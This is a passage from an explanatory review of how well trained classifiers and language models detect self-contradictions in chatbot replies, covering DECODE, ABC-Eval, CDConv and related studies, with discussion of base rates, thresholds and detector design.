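| Dialogue NLI | 57.19 | 60.34 | 76.54 | 75.26 |
| Adversarial NLI, third round | 82.21 | 59.69 | 81.59 | 70.52 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | not reported | not reported | 77.40 | 73.17 |
| All five datasets | 97.46 | 77.09 | 94.19 | 83.64 |
| All except DECODE | 84.42 | 61.91 | 86.67 | 77.36 |

When trained on DECODE, the unstructured detector is almost four points better than the utterance-based one on contradictions written by people, but nearly 15 points worse on those by chatbots. A developer who tested only on human-written conversations would choose the wrong design for a chatbot, and could also choose the wrong pre-trained model. With the utterance-based design, BART scored 94.47% on the human-written test, slightly better than RoBERTa, but only 79.19% on the human-bot test. Nie and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa transferred better because its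 pre-training text was more varied.

Training on DECODE instead of Dialogue NLI improved the utterance-based detector by almost 17 points on human-written conversations and by nine points on human-bot ones. The gain on human-written conversations is probably larger because those test examples came from the same writing task as the training examples. The human-bot gain is therefore better evidence that the detector learned something general about contradictions from DECODE.

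Although Dialogue NLI was made for conversation, training on it gave the utterance-based detector about the same accuracy as training on SNLI and MultiNLI, two general datasets. The difference was one point on the human-written test and two on the human-bot test. Dialogue NLI did help the detector find the right evidence. The detector got both the verdict and the evidence exactly right for 63.09% of the human-written conversations after training on Dialogue NLI, compared with 47.70% after training on the general datasets.

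The unstructured detector did especially badly when trained on Dialogue NLI, scoring 57.19% on the human-written test, probably because Dialogue NLI contains pairs of single sentences while the test used whole conversations. The utterance-based detector, which breaks a conversation into pairs like these, scored 19 points higher with the same training data.

Small differences on the human-bot test mean little because it has only 764 conversations. The utterance-based detector got 647 right (84.69%) when trained on DECODE alone and 639 when trained on all five datasets, but the margin of error on the first score is about 2.6 points either way. That score may also be partly luck, since it is the highest of the 18 that Nie and colleagues report for this test. The gap between the two designs is much too large to be due to chance.

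On the human-written test, the utterance-based detector trained on DECODE got both the verdict and the evidence exactly right in 80.86% of conversations, about 12 points below its accuracy on the verdict alone. Nearly all of this gap must come from contradictory conversations, since the others have no evidence to find. In roughly a quarter of the contradictory conversations, the detector correctly flagged the last utterance but marked too many earlier utterances, too few or the wrong ones. Overall, 87.9% of the utterances it marked as evidence were correct, and it found 87.2% of those that the writers had marked, according to an earlier version of the paper by Nie and colleagues.

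### Removing the contradicted turns

If a detector recognises contradictions by comparing statements, it should stop flagging a reply once the conflicting statement is removed. Nie and colleagues tested this by deleting the marked evidence from the contradictory conversations in the main test. They deleted utterances two at a time so that the speakers still took turns, and left the last utterance unchanged.

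In one of these conversations, a speaker hears that dinner was Brussels sprouts and liver and answers, "Oh, disgusting." The same speaker later writes that the meal "sounds delicious to me!" Removing the first remark changes the correct label to non-contradiction, because the second remark then conflicts with nothing the speaker has said.

Nie and colleagues also made a test in which the correct label stays the same. They inserted two random utterances between the contradictory statements, which makes the conversation longer without resolving the conflict. The table shows how often each detector, trained on DECODE, was right:

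| Test | Correct label | Unstructured | Utterance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns added | contradiction | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Contradicted turns removed | non-contradiction | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The two results should be read together, because a detector that flagged every conversation would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second. The unstructured detector wrongly flagged 65.6% of the conversations whose contradicted turns had been removed. Its 96.85% accuracy on the main test means it wrongly flagged at most 6.3% of the ordinary conversations. It was therefore at least ten times as likely to raise a false alarm when the last utterance came from someone who had been asked to write a contradiction.

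Nie and colleagues conclude that the unstructured detector had learned superficial patterns in the training data, which is plausible given how they built DECODE. Workers deliberately wrote contradictory endings for half of the conversations, while people who were just chatting wrote the endings of the other half. A sudden reversal of tone or an emphatic denial may be enough to tell the two kinds of ending apart. These cues remain when the evidence is removed, and they work equally well in the main test because the same kind of workers wrote its contradictions. Chatbots don't contradict themselves on purpose, so their contradictions may lack these cues, which would explain much of the drop to 70.03%.

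The unstructured detector made some use of the conversation history, since it was right on 34.4% of the altered conversations. If it had used only the ending, it would have flagged nearly all of them, as it did the originals, and been right on only a few per cent.

The utterance-based detector did better, but it still flagged 21.6% of conversations after the contradicted turns were removed, compared with at most about 5% of ordinary conversations. The 5% limit is inferred from the detector's overall accuracy of 93.19% and the share of the original contradictions it caught. That share cannot have exceeded the 91.5% it caught with turns added, because its score is a maximum over turns, and adding turns cannot lower a maximum. Some of the flags raised after the removal may have been justified, because a writer who overlooked one of the contradicted utterances would have left a real contradiction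 in place. Others probably show that this detector also learned to recognise the style of the endings.

When Nie and colleagues removed the other speaker's utterances from the unstructured detector's input, its accuracy on the human-bot test rose by three points, to 73.17%, still far below the pairwise detector's 84.69%. Most of the pairwise detector's advantage therefore seems to come from comparing utterances one pair at a time. Training on pairs may discourage the detector from relying on the last utterance alone, since a contradictory last utterance conflicts with only some of the earlier ones.

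Later test sets try to keep such cues out from the start. The instructions for generating contradictions in *RankJudge* forbid obviously reversing the earlier wording or repeating the earlier claim just before contradicting it, so a detector has to compare what the two turns mean.

### Corrections to the human-bot test

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting*, found a flaw in the human-bot test. In about a third of its conversations without a contradiction, the chatbot has taken only one turn, so it has nothing earlier to contradict and the utterance-based detector has no pairs to compare. If the detector automatically labels these conversations correctly, its accuracy drops from 84.69% overall to about 82% on the rest.

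Jin and colleagues therefore relabelled the data. They took 507 of the conversations and judged each chatbot reply against the replies before it, which gave 1,889 examples, including 453 contradictions. They also marked the evidence, which the original human-bot test lacked. On a balanced selection of 906 examples, an utterance-based detector trained on DECODE had a precision of 89.4% and a recall of 70.6%, for an F1 of 78.9%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 81%, close to the estimate above, and most of the detector's errors were missed contradictions.

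Some of those misses happened because the chatbot's reply could not be understood by itself. In one conversation, a chatbot writes that it is a huge fan of Star Wars. The user says they have never seen a Star Wars film, and the chatbot answers, "Neither have I." The detector compares only the chatbot's own replies, so its input leaves out the user's message, which shows what "Neither have I" refers to. In a sample from the relabelled test, 58.4% of the replies contained a pronoun or an omission that a reader could resolve only from the rest of the conversation.

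Adding the user's preceding message to each reply lowered the detector's F1 from 78.9% to 76.0%. Jin and colleagues instead trained a language model to rewrite each reply as a complete statement, using 40,000 utterances that human annotators had checked and rewritten where necessary. For example, "Neither have I" became "I have never seen a Star Wars movie", and the detector then caught the contradiction. Rewriting every reply raised F1 from 78.9% to 80.9%, and the share of examples with both the right verdict and the right evidence rose from 69.9% to 73.6%.

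The gain is modest because incomplete replies cause only some of the misses. Jin and colleagues examined 95 contradictions the detector had missed and found that the last reply was incomplete in 28. The rewriting model fixed 15 of these, and careful rewriting by hand fixed 18. In one case, a chatbot claimed to have two daughters and then gave their ages as 4, 5 and 8. Completing the sentence was not enough there, because the detector would also have had to count the ages.

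Jin and colleagues also ran the original detector, without rewriting, on all 1,889 examples, about a quarter of which are contradictions. Its recall was the same as on the balanced selection, but there were more non-contradictory replies to flag by mistake, so its precision fell from 89.4% to 73.2% and its F1 from 78.9% to 71.9%. Contradictions are even rarer in the unfiltered conversations that Nie and colleagues collected, where their best detector had an F1 of only 36.2%.

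## How accurate are contradiction detectors in ordinary conversation?

Nie and colleagues also ran their detectors on every chatbot reply in the full conversations from which the balanced human-bot test was drawn. Contradictions are much rarer in these conversations than in the test. The conversations are also closer to ordinary use, although some workers had instructions to provoke contradictions. All the detectors below use RoBERTa and the default threshold of 0.5.

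| Design and training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance-based, DECODE | 23.94% | 74.28% | 36.21% | 0.872 |
| Utterance-based, all five datasets | 23.35% | 71.65% | 35.23% | 0.850 |
| Utterance-based, Adversarial NLI | 22.52% | 41.73% | 29.26% | 0.764 |
| Utterance-based, Dialogue NLI | 16.32% | 65.09% | 26.09% | 0.793 |
| Unstructured, DECODE | 17.05% | 50.13% | 25.45% | 0.734 |

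The best detector, which scored 84.69% on the balanced test, caught 283 of the 381 contradictions in ordinary conversation. It also raised 899 false alarms, so about three in four of its flags were wrong.

### How many sound replies did it flag?

The false-alarm rate depends on how many sound replies the detector read, and that number is not entirely clear. Nie and colleagues report 8,933 utterances in total. If these were all chatbot replies, 8,552 were sound and the false-alarm rate was 10.5%.

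However, the total of 8,933 probably includes the users' messages. The detector's 1,182 flags were 22.9% of the chatbots' utterances, which implies about 5,160 chatbot replies. The figures for two of the other detectors imply almost the same number. If the total does include users' messages, 7.4% of the chatbots' replies were contradictions and the false-alarm rate was about 19%. The figures don't fit perfectly, since 764 conversations with strictly alternating speakers could include at most about 4,850 chatbot replies, but 8,933 chatbot replies would fit much worse.

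The detector flagged only 5.5% of human-written messages. It flagged 74.3% of the chatbot replies that all three annotators considered contradictory, and about 45% of those that only one or two did. The unstructured detector separated these groups less clearly, flagging 14.0% of human-written messages and 50.1% of the replies that all three annotators considered contradictory.

The 74.3% equals the detector's recall, so the 381 contradictions are apparently only those all annotators agreed on. Some of the 899 false alarms must then be replies that at least one annotator did find contradictory, so the 24% precision slightly understates how well the detector performs.

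### Why F1 depends on the base rate

If *r* is a detector's recall, *f* its false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f* × (1 − *b*) / *b*).

*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, gives an equivalent formula. The last term multiplies the false-alarm rate by the number of sound replies per faulty reply. That number is 1 on a balanced test set and 99 when 1% of replies are faulty, so a false-alarm rate that hardly affects the score in the first case dominates it in the second.

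The table shows what the best detector's F1 would be at different base rates if its recall stayed at 74.28%. It covers both readings of the 8,933 utterances.

| Base rate | F1 with 18.8% false alarms | F1 with 10.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 80% |
| As in the unfiltered conversations (7.4% or 4.3%) | 36% | 36% |
| 1% | 7% | 12% |

The same detector may therefore have an F1 of 36% or 80% depending on the base rate of contradictions, so neither figure means much without that rate. If 7.4% of replies are contradictory, flagging every reply would give an F1 of only about 14%, so the detector is far better than its 36% might suggest to someone used to balanced tests.

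The base rate explains only part of the difference between the two human-bot tests. The balanced test had 382 contradictions, presumably almost the same ones. If the detector also caught 74% of those, its overall accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged only about 5% of the sound examples, for an F1 of about 83%. At a base rate of 7.4%, the F1 would fall to 63%. The rest of the drop to 36% would come from sound replies that were harder to classify. The balanced test had fewer of these because three annotators had confirmed its labels and about a third of its sound conversations contained only one chatbot turn.

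*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes a common version of this problem, in which researchers keep every example of a rare class but discard most of the common class. This makes precision and F1 look better than they would be in use. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recalculating both scores at a fixed reference base rate so that detectors can be compared across datasets. This corrects for the number of sound replies but not for how difficult they are to classify.

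The same arithmetic applies to toxicity, which can be much rarer than self-contradiction when users are cooperative. If only 1% of messages were offensive and the classifier trained on BAD kept the error rates assumed earlier, its F1 would fall from 80.8% to about 13%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false positives are the main source of error when a language model is used to measure how common a rare violation is.

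Balanced tests will probably become less representative as chatbots improve. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, generated 38,400 conversations between language models, partly because faults are getting harder to find. They then chose 100 conversations per language for people to label, aiming for an equal distribution of faults. This is a sensible way to get enough examples of each fault, but a detector's precision on such a set is a poor guide to its precision in everyday use.

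### A second test, with two sets of human labels

The second test uses conversations between students and four chatbots, which Finch and colleagues collected without asking anyone to provoke the chatbots. The chatbots were BlenderBot 2, BART-FiD-RAG, Emora, and a version of BlenderBot that uses a DECODE classifier to choose between possible replies. The dataset, called ABC-Eval, has 100 conversations with each chatbot, averaging 30 turns.

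Trained annotators labelled every chatbot reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, including self-contradiction. Before labelling consistency faults, they practised on three conversations and saw corrections after each. Those who made mistakes on three or more turns of the last practice conversation could not take part.

In 2023, Finch and colleagues tested automatic detectors on 108 of these conversations, which contained 1,634 chatbot replies. They chose conversations with two rounds of human labels, scored each detector against both rounds, and averaged the results.

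The two detectors were the RoBERTa classifier trained on DECODE and ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT received the conversation so far, the next reply and a definition of self-contradiction, and had to write out its reasoning before answering yes or no. Finch and colleagues rewrote the instructions written for human annotators because ChatGPT misinterpreted them. Adding the examples that had helped the annotators made ChatGPT less accurate.

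The table shows their results for self-contradiction. The last row is calculated from the number of replies that the annotators flagged.

| Detector | Replies flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE classifier | 215 | 22.8% | 49.1% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 250 | 14.6% | 35.9% | 20.7% | 83.0% |
| Second human | 101 | not reported | not reported | 44.3% | 93.1% |
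| Flagging nothing | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% | about 94% |

Even a trained person is slightly less accurate than a detector that flags nothing, so F1 is the more useful score here.

The F1 of 44.3% between the two rounds of human labels is surprisingly low. The scores imply that annotators flagged about 101 replies in each round but only about 45 in both. They may have overlooked some contradictions in these long conversations. Other cases may have been matters of judgement, because at least the definition given to ChatGPT also covered replies that were "extremely implausible" given what the chatbot had already written.

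Human agreement is the most useful benchmark for these scores. The DECODE classifier's F1 of 31.1% is about 70% of what another trained person achieves, and ChatGPT's is a little under half. A detector could exceed human agreement, since one that flagged exactly the 45 replies on which both rounds agreed would have an F1 of about 61%.

The DECODE classifier's recall was 49.1% here, compared with 74.28% in the earlier test. One likely reason is that a reply counted as contradictory if even one annotator thought it was. In the earlier test, the utterance-based detector flagged a similar share, about 45%, of the replies that only one or two annotators had considered contradictory. The BlenderBot version that used the DECODE classifier may also have lowered recall, because it had already avoided many replies that the classifier would flag. Its remaining contradictions were disproportionately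 ones the classifier misses.

The classifier's false-alarm rate was about 11%, close to the lower estimate for the earlier test. The two F1 scores, 31.1% and 36.2%, are therefore similar even though it caught a much smaller share of the contradictions in ABC-Eval.

### ChatGPT-3.5's mistakes

Finch and colleagues examined 40 disagreements between ChatGPT and the annotators for each of nine behaviours. The most common problem, in 23% of cases, was ignorance of ordinary human experience. In 14%, ChatGPT overlooked something from earlier in the conversation, and in another 14% it stretched the definition it had been given. These percentages cover all nine behaviours, so they may differ for self-contradiction alone.

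Two of their examples involve self-contradiction:

- **A missed contradiction.** A chatbot wrote that it had not heard of a singer. After the user recommended her latest album, the chatbot called it "amazing" and praised its distinct sound. ChatGPT saw no contradiction, although someone who has never heard of a singer is unlikely to have an opinion of her album.
- **A false alarm.** A user wrote that life was returning to normal after the pandemic, and the chatbot asked how long it would take for the pandemic to be completely over. ChatGPT attributed the user's remark to the chatbot and concluded that the chatbot had contradicted itself.

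Finch and colleagues suggest comparing the reply with each earlier turn separately, as the utterance-based detector does. That would probably help when a detector overlooks a statement or mixes up the speakers, but not in the singer example, where the difficulty is understanding what the two statements imply. A year later, Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue You Can Trust*, tested the newer GPT-4o on ABC-Eval and reported that it still struggled with self-contradiction.

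ChatGPT had one clear advantage, which was its price. Labelling one conversation for self-contradiction cost about $0.02, compared with $0.29 for a human annotator.

### Choosing a threshold

A developer who finds that most flags are wrong can raise the threshold, at the risk of missing more contradictions.

Nie and colleagues published results for only one threshold, but their AUC allows a rough estimate of the others if the detector's scores for contradictions and for sound replies are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 74 are contradictory. The first row uses the published results and the other two are estimates.

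| Threshold | Contradictions caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as published | 55 | 174 | 24% | 36% |
| Stricter | 36 | 46 | 44% | 46% |
| Very strict | 17 | 9 | 65% | 34% |

With the stricter threshold, the developer would lose 19 correct flags and avoid 128 false alarms. F1 would also rise, so this detector can probably do better than the published 36.2%.

The default threshold of 0.5 is a poor fit for ordinary conversation because half of DECODE's training conversations end in a contradiction. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate for such data, a score of 0.5 means a reply is as likely to be contradictory as not. When only 7.4% of replies are contradictory, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 7%, and a contradiction is more likely than not only when the score is above about 0.93. These numbers are only a guide for the utterance-based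 detector, because it takes the highest of several scores.

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged reply. Nie and colleagues suggest using their detector for "strict blocking" of inconsistent replies. High recall is useful for that, and a false alarm may do little harm if the chatbot has another good reply. *Soda-Eval* (2024) also argues for favoring recall over precision when looking for faults in conversations, after finding that most of GPT-4's errors were false alarms. Favoring recall is harder to justify when a person has to review every flag. At the default threshold, a reviewer would read about four flagged replies for each real contradiction, and far more if contradictions were rarer.

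### Ranking chatbots with an imprecise detector

A developer comparing two chatbots may only need to know which one contradicts itself more often. Nie and colleagues tested whether their detector could help by comparing its average score for each type of chatbot with the share of that chatbot's utterances that people had identified as contradictions. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

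A detector can rank chatbots correctly even when most of its individual flags are wrong, because false alarms add a similar amount to every chatbot's total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship, which in the notation used above is

*p* = *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *b*,

where *p* is the share of replies that the detector flags. As long as *r* is greater than *f*, a higher rate of contradiction produces more flags. With a recall of 74.3% and a false-alarm rate of 18.8%, the detector would flag 21.0% of replies from a chatbot that contradicts itself 4% of the time, and 25.5% from one that does so 12% of the time.

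That difference of 4.5 points is small, so the comparison needs many replies. Nie and colleagues included chatbots with as few as 180 replies. At that sample size, the flagged share has a standard error of about three points for each chatbot, and chance could easily reverse the chatbots' ranking. With 2,000 replies each, the standard error would be about one point. Human labels can separate chatbots with less data. In ABC-Eval, Finch and colleagues found statistically significant differences in self-contradiction between five of the six pairs of chatbots, using 32 conversations per chatbot.

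The ranking also assumes that the detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate for every chatbot, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. This probably wasn't true in the comparison by Nie and colleagues. Their plot spans contradiction rates of roughly 4% to 12%, but average detector scores of roughly 15% to 50%. If the detector scored every chatbot's replies in the same way, the difference of about 8 points in contradiction rates could explain at most about 8 of the 35 points in average scores. Most of the variation must therefore have another cause, probably that the detector gave higher scores to non-contradictory replies from some chatbots than from others. Those chatbots also happened to contradict themselves more, but a new chatbot might not follow this pattern.

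Estimating how often a chatbot contradicts itself is harder than ranking it against other chatbots. Rearranging the formula gives *b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the detector flags 25% of a chatbot's replies, the estimate is 11% with a false-alarm rate of 18.8%, but only 6% with a false-alarm rate of 22%. The developer would need human labels for that chatbot to know which estimate is right.

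A low number of flags can also be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied language models that check conversations with agents handling transactions. One such checker flagged nothing in a set of conversations, but this could not show that faults were rare, because the checkers found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault.

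## Which contradictions by chatbots do trained detectors miss?

A RoBERTa detector trained on DECODE caught 74% of the contradictions in the conversations that Nie and colleagues collected, and a similar one caught 49% of those in ABC-Eval. Both detectors learned from contradictions that people wrote on purpose, which may differ from those chatbots produce by accident. The utterance-based design compares only the chatbot's own turns, so it also misses contradictions that depend on what the user wrote.

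### Training on chatbots' own contradictions

If training on human-written examples is the problem, a detector should do better when trained on contradictions by chatbots. Few of these were available, with only 382 in DECODE's human-bot test, until Sato, Akama and colleagues collected more than 10,000 for *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*.

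They obtained the contradictions with follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the other speaker has said. Half of a sample of 50 contradictions from DECODE's human-bot test were replies to such questions. In one example, a speaker mentions hurting a toe doing ballet, and the other later asks whether they practise often. A chatbot writing the first speaker's reply said, "I don't do ballet myself, I was just watching a performance."

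To find follow-up questions in existing conversations between people, Sato and colleagues scored each question *q* against an earlier statement *r*:

score = *P*(*q* | conversation up to and including *r*) / *P*(*q* | conversation with *r* removed)

Here *P* is the probability that BlenderBot assigns to the question as the next message. If removing the statement makes the question much less likely, the question is probably about that statement. The ballet question might be 1,000 times as likely with the remark about the toe as without it, whereas "How are you today?" would score close to 1.

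Sato and colleagues selected 4,350 high-scoring conversations from about 59,000 and had eight chatbots reply to each. The chatbots were two versions of Baidu's Plato, four of BlenderBot, Meta's OPT-66B and ChatGPT. Three raters compared every reply with the earlier statement. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two raters saw a contradiction, and as consistent if none did. This gave 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies. The rule excludes replies that only one rater found contradictory, apparently about a fifth of the total, so the collection lacks the hardest cases.

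They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16,046 examples, half contradictory and half consistent, from either DECODE or the new collection. For each chatbot, they trained a new detector on the other seven chatbots' replies, leaving out any conversation that appeared in the test. The table gives percentage accuracy on balanced tests, where guessing would score 50%.

| Author of the test replies | Trained on DECODE | Trained on other chatbots' replies |
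|---|---|---|
| People (DECODE's main test) | 95.2 | 84.2 |
| Plato-2 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Plato-XL | 57.5 | 73.5 |
| BlenderBot 1 | 61.5 | 71.5 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 54.0 | 75.0 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion parameters | 65.5 | 76.5 |
| BlenderBot 3, 30 billion parameters | 55.5 | 74.5 |
| OPT-66B | 56.5 | 69.0 |
| ChatGPT | 65.0 | 79.0 |

Training on other chatbots' replies raised average accuracy on chatbots from 59.4% to 74.9%. Each chatbot's test had only 200 replies, which gives a margin of error of six or seven points, so the differences between chatbots mean little. But accuracy rose by at least ten points on all eight.

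Even the better detector was wrong about a quarter of the time, and its task was easier than it would be in real use. Sato and colleagues gave it the reply with the one relevant earlier statement, so it did not have to search the conversation for a conflict.

The detector trained on chatbots' replies also missed 23% of the contradictions that people had written for DECODE, though it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the consistent endings. The distance between the conflicting statements doesn't explain the misses, since the detector caught 76% of the human-written contradictions when the earlier statement was in the message just before the other speaker's last turn, and 89% when it was eight messages further back.

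### Selection with a DECODE detector

The DECODE detector's low scores on chatbots, 54.0% to 65.5%, are due in large part to how Sato and colleagues chose the replies. To collect contradictions efficiently, they had each chatbot generate 100 candidate replies to a question and kept the one that an existing DECODE-trained detector scored as most contradictory. Even the consistent replies in the test are therefore ones that such a detector had scored as the most contradictory of 100.

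The selection is evidence that the DECODE detector can recognise chatbots' contradictions. In a trial with seven of the chatbots, Sato and colleagues instead kept the candidate to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability. When the questions were high-scoring, only 4.7% of those replies drew objections from at least four of ten raters. In the full collection, about 34% of the same chatbots' replies to similar questions drew objections from at least two of three raters. The panels used different standards, but that difference can hardly account for a sevenfold increase.

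The choice of replies also suggests that many of the DECODE detector's errors were false alarms. It caught 4,378 (76%) of the 5,755 contradictory replies that the detectors trained on chatbots had caught. If it caught the same share of all contradictions, its average accuracy of 59.4% would mean that it wrongly flagged about 57% of consistent replies. Its actual recall was probably lower, since this estimate leaves out the contradictions that the other detectors missed, but false alarms would still make up a large part of its errors.

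Selection doesn't explain the whole gap, though. A detector trained on four NLI datasets other than DECODE averaged 64.8% on the chatbots' replies, about five points better than the DECODE detector and ten points worse than the detectors trained on chatbots' replies. Adding DECODE to those four datasets, while keeping the total number of examples the same, raised accuracy on human-written contradictions from 85.6% to 93.5% but did not raise it on the chatbots' replies.

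Sato and colleagues also tested their detectors on replies in two other collections of conversations, where the questions were not necessarily follow-ups. Training on chatbots' replies again gave higher accuracy, 64% to 82% compared with 52% to 68% for training on DECODE. However, they had chosen these replies in the same way, so the DECODE detector was again at a disadvantage.

DECODE's human-bot test is the fairest comparison because nobody had used a detector to pick its replies. With equal amounts of training data, the detector trained on chatbots' replies scored 78.7% and the one trained on DECODE scored 74.9%. A detector trained on all of DECODE, almost twice as much data, scored 82.9%. No detector was trained on both chatbots' replies and DECODE. Sato and colleagues suspect that DECODE helped because its training set and this test both contain conversations between people who have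 just met. So chatbots' own contradictions are probably better training examples than human-written ones, but by much less than it appears from the table.

Large language models seem to do better on these replies, since *VISTA* reports an F1 of 89.1% for GPT-5 on a balanced sample of 500.

 *VISTA* (2025) describes a way of checking the claims in a conversation one at a time.

### Mixed and ambiguous replies

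Sato and colleagues found two ways in which chatbots' contradictions differ from those in DECODE. One is that a chatbot's reply often contradicts itself as well as the earlier statement. In one conversation, a speaker planned to travel to a new place, and the other speaker asked where it was. OPT-66B, replying for the first speaker, said it had already visited the place and liked it, then added that the place was in a country it had never visited.

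For seven of the chatbots, between 4 and 12 of the 50 contradictions sampled from each had this fault, or 14% overall. Sato and colleagues found none among ChatGPT's 50, which suggests that the fault is becoming less common, although a sample of that size could easily miss a fault that occurs in a few per cent of contradictions.

Such replies are hard to score for a detector that compares the whole reply with one earlier turn. The first half of OPT-66B's reply conflicts with the plan to visit somewhere new and the second half agrees with it, but the detector must give the pair a single score. If a reply contradicts only itself, no earlier turn conflicts with it. Training data rarely helps, because people seldom write contradictions like this. *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them* (2024) presents 27,180 annotated conversations with human-written inconsistencies, but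 lists contradictions within a single utterance among the kinds it does not cover.

Chatbots' contradictions are also more ambiguous than human-written ones. In one dialogue, a speaker says that they had a promising interview today, and the other asks how it went. Plato-2 replies that it must have gone well "because they called me back to set up an interview". The reply is consistent if the call was about a second interview, but contradictory if it was about the first. When at least one of three raters saw a contradiction, the other two agreed in 30.4% of cases for chatbot replies, compared with 78.4% for human-written contradictions in DECODE.

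Ambiguous wording probably accounts for only part of that difference. The DECODE figure comes from endings that people had written as contradictions, whereas most of the chatbots' replies were consistent, so a careless rater had more chances to object alone. Suppose three raters all spotted 30 obvious contradictions, and each had a 10% chance of mistakenly objecting to each of 70 consistent replies. About 19 of the 70 would draw at least one objection, so the raters would be unanimous in only about 61% of the cases where anyone objected, even though nothing was ambiguous.

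Sato and colleagues checked whether ambiguity explains why the DECODE detector missed some contradictions. They called a contradiction ambiguous if only two of the three raters identified it. Ambiguous cases made up 51.3% of the contradictions that only the detectors trained on chatbot replies caught, compared with 43.3% of those that the DECODE detector also caught. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the misses must have other causes. Some of the ambiguous cases may not be misses, since one of the three raters agreed with the DECODE detector.

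The chatbots also sometimes confused the two speakers. In one conversation, one speaker had photographed the snow at the weekend, and the other said that they "just had rain". Plato-2, replying for the photographer, wrote that "we got to enjoy the cold rain!", which attributed the other speaker's weather to the photographer.

### Meaning carried by other turns

A detector that reads only the chatbot's turns could catch the conflict between snow and rain, but it couldn't tell where the mention of rain came from. Sometimes it can't catch the conflict either. In a four-message conversation from *CDConv*, a chatbot names "Dogs, cats" as the animals it likes and then says that it dislikes cats. Without the user's question, "Dogs, cats" is just a list, neither true nor false, so the later reply can't contradict it.

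Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, who created *CDConv*, built 11,660 such conversations in Chinese. They took the user's opening question from an existing collection, let one of two chatbots, EVA or PLATO, reply, and used a program to write the user's second message. The program imitated behaviour that tends to bring out contradictions, such as rephrasing the first question, replacing a word with its opposite or giving a very short answer. After the chatbot had replied again, two annotators labelled the result, and a third joined them if they disagreed. Of the final conversations, 4,351 end in a contradiction of one of three types:

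- **Intra-sentence contradiction** (12%): the reply contradicts itself. Asked whether it has children, the chatbot answers, "No, I only have a daughter."
- **Role confusion** (18%): the chatbot replies as if it were the user. It says that it is in its third year of junior high school and asks, "and you?" The user only says "Emm", and the chatbot answers its own question: "Older than you, I'm in the third year of senior high."
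- **History contradiction** (70%): the reply conflicts with an earlier message. The chatbot says that it is in Beijing and then that it is in Shanghai.

Some history contradictions are not self-contradictions. In one example, the user says chrysanthemums are beautiful when they bloom in autumn, then asks whether the chatbot knows when they bloom, and the chatbot says it doesn't. Questions about the user's own earlier message produced 30% of the contradictory conversations, and many of these are probably closer to what Finch and colleagues call partner contradiction.

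Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned three Chinese language models on 60% of the conversations. They compared three kinds of input, including the chatbot's two replies (as in the utterance-based design) and the whole conversation joined together.

The third, called hierarchical, runs three classifiers in sequence until one finds a contradiction, and that classifier decides the label. Each reads only as much of the conversation as its type of contradiction requires. The first looks for contradictions within a sentence. The second looks for role confusion in the last three messages, because it must determine whether the reply answers the user's last message or the chatbot's own previous one. The third uses all four messages to look for a conflict with the history.

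The table gives F1 scores in per cent for RoBERTa. The overall score averages the F1 for contradictory and for consistent replies.

| Input | Overall | History | Role confusion | Intra-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's two replies | 73.7 | 63.4 | 46.5 | 29.1 |
| Whole conversation | 77.0 | 70.9 | 43.3 | 28.8 |
| Hierarchical | 78.1 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 33.0 |

Adding the user's messages raised the score for history contradictions by 7.5 points, but the extra text made role confusion harder to detect. The hierarchical method kept this gain without making role confusion harder to detect. It scored slightly higher on role confusion with another model, ERNIE, reaching its best score of 49.5%.

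In this test the detector also had to name the right type of contradiction, so a role confusion flagged as a history contradiction counted as an error. The low scores for the two rarer types therefore do not mean that it passed most of these replies as consistent. The scores were probably also low because the training set had few examples of these types, with roughly 320 intra-sentence contradictions and 460 role confusions, compared with more than 1,800 history contradictions. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the models had seen too little conversation during pre-training.

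Training on general NLI data worked much less well than training on examples from chatbots. Models trained only on two large Chinese NLI datasets classified at most 65.6% of the conversations correctly, three points more than a detector that flags nothing. The best hierarchical detector classified 80.4% correctly.

Reading the whole conversation helped on *CDConv*, although it had hurt on DECODE's human-bot test. The training data may explain the difference. A detector trained on DECODE could learn to recognise the style of its contradictory endings. In *CDConv* the same two chatbots wrote all the replies, so style is a weaker clue, which may lead the detector to rely more on the context. The conversations are also very short, so the conflicting message is never far away.

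Some errors remained even with the full conversation, because the detector lacked knowledge or could not do the arithmetic:

| Chatbot's first reply | Chatbot's second reply | What the detector got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It likes dogs. | It doesn't like animals, but it likes dogs. | It sometimes missed the contradiction, although a dog is an animal. |
| It works two or three hours a day. | It works from 8:30 am to 6:30 pm. | It missed the contradiction, although the second reply amounts to ten hours. |
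| It belongs to the Hui, an ethnic group in China. | It is Hui and comes from Yulin, a Chinese city. | It flagged a contradiction where there was none. |

### Completing a reply before comparing it

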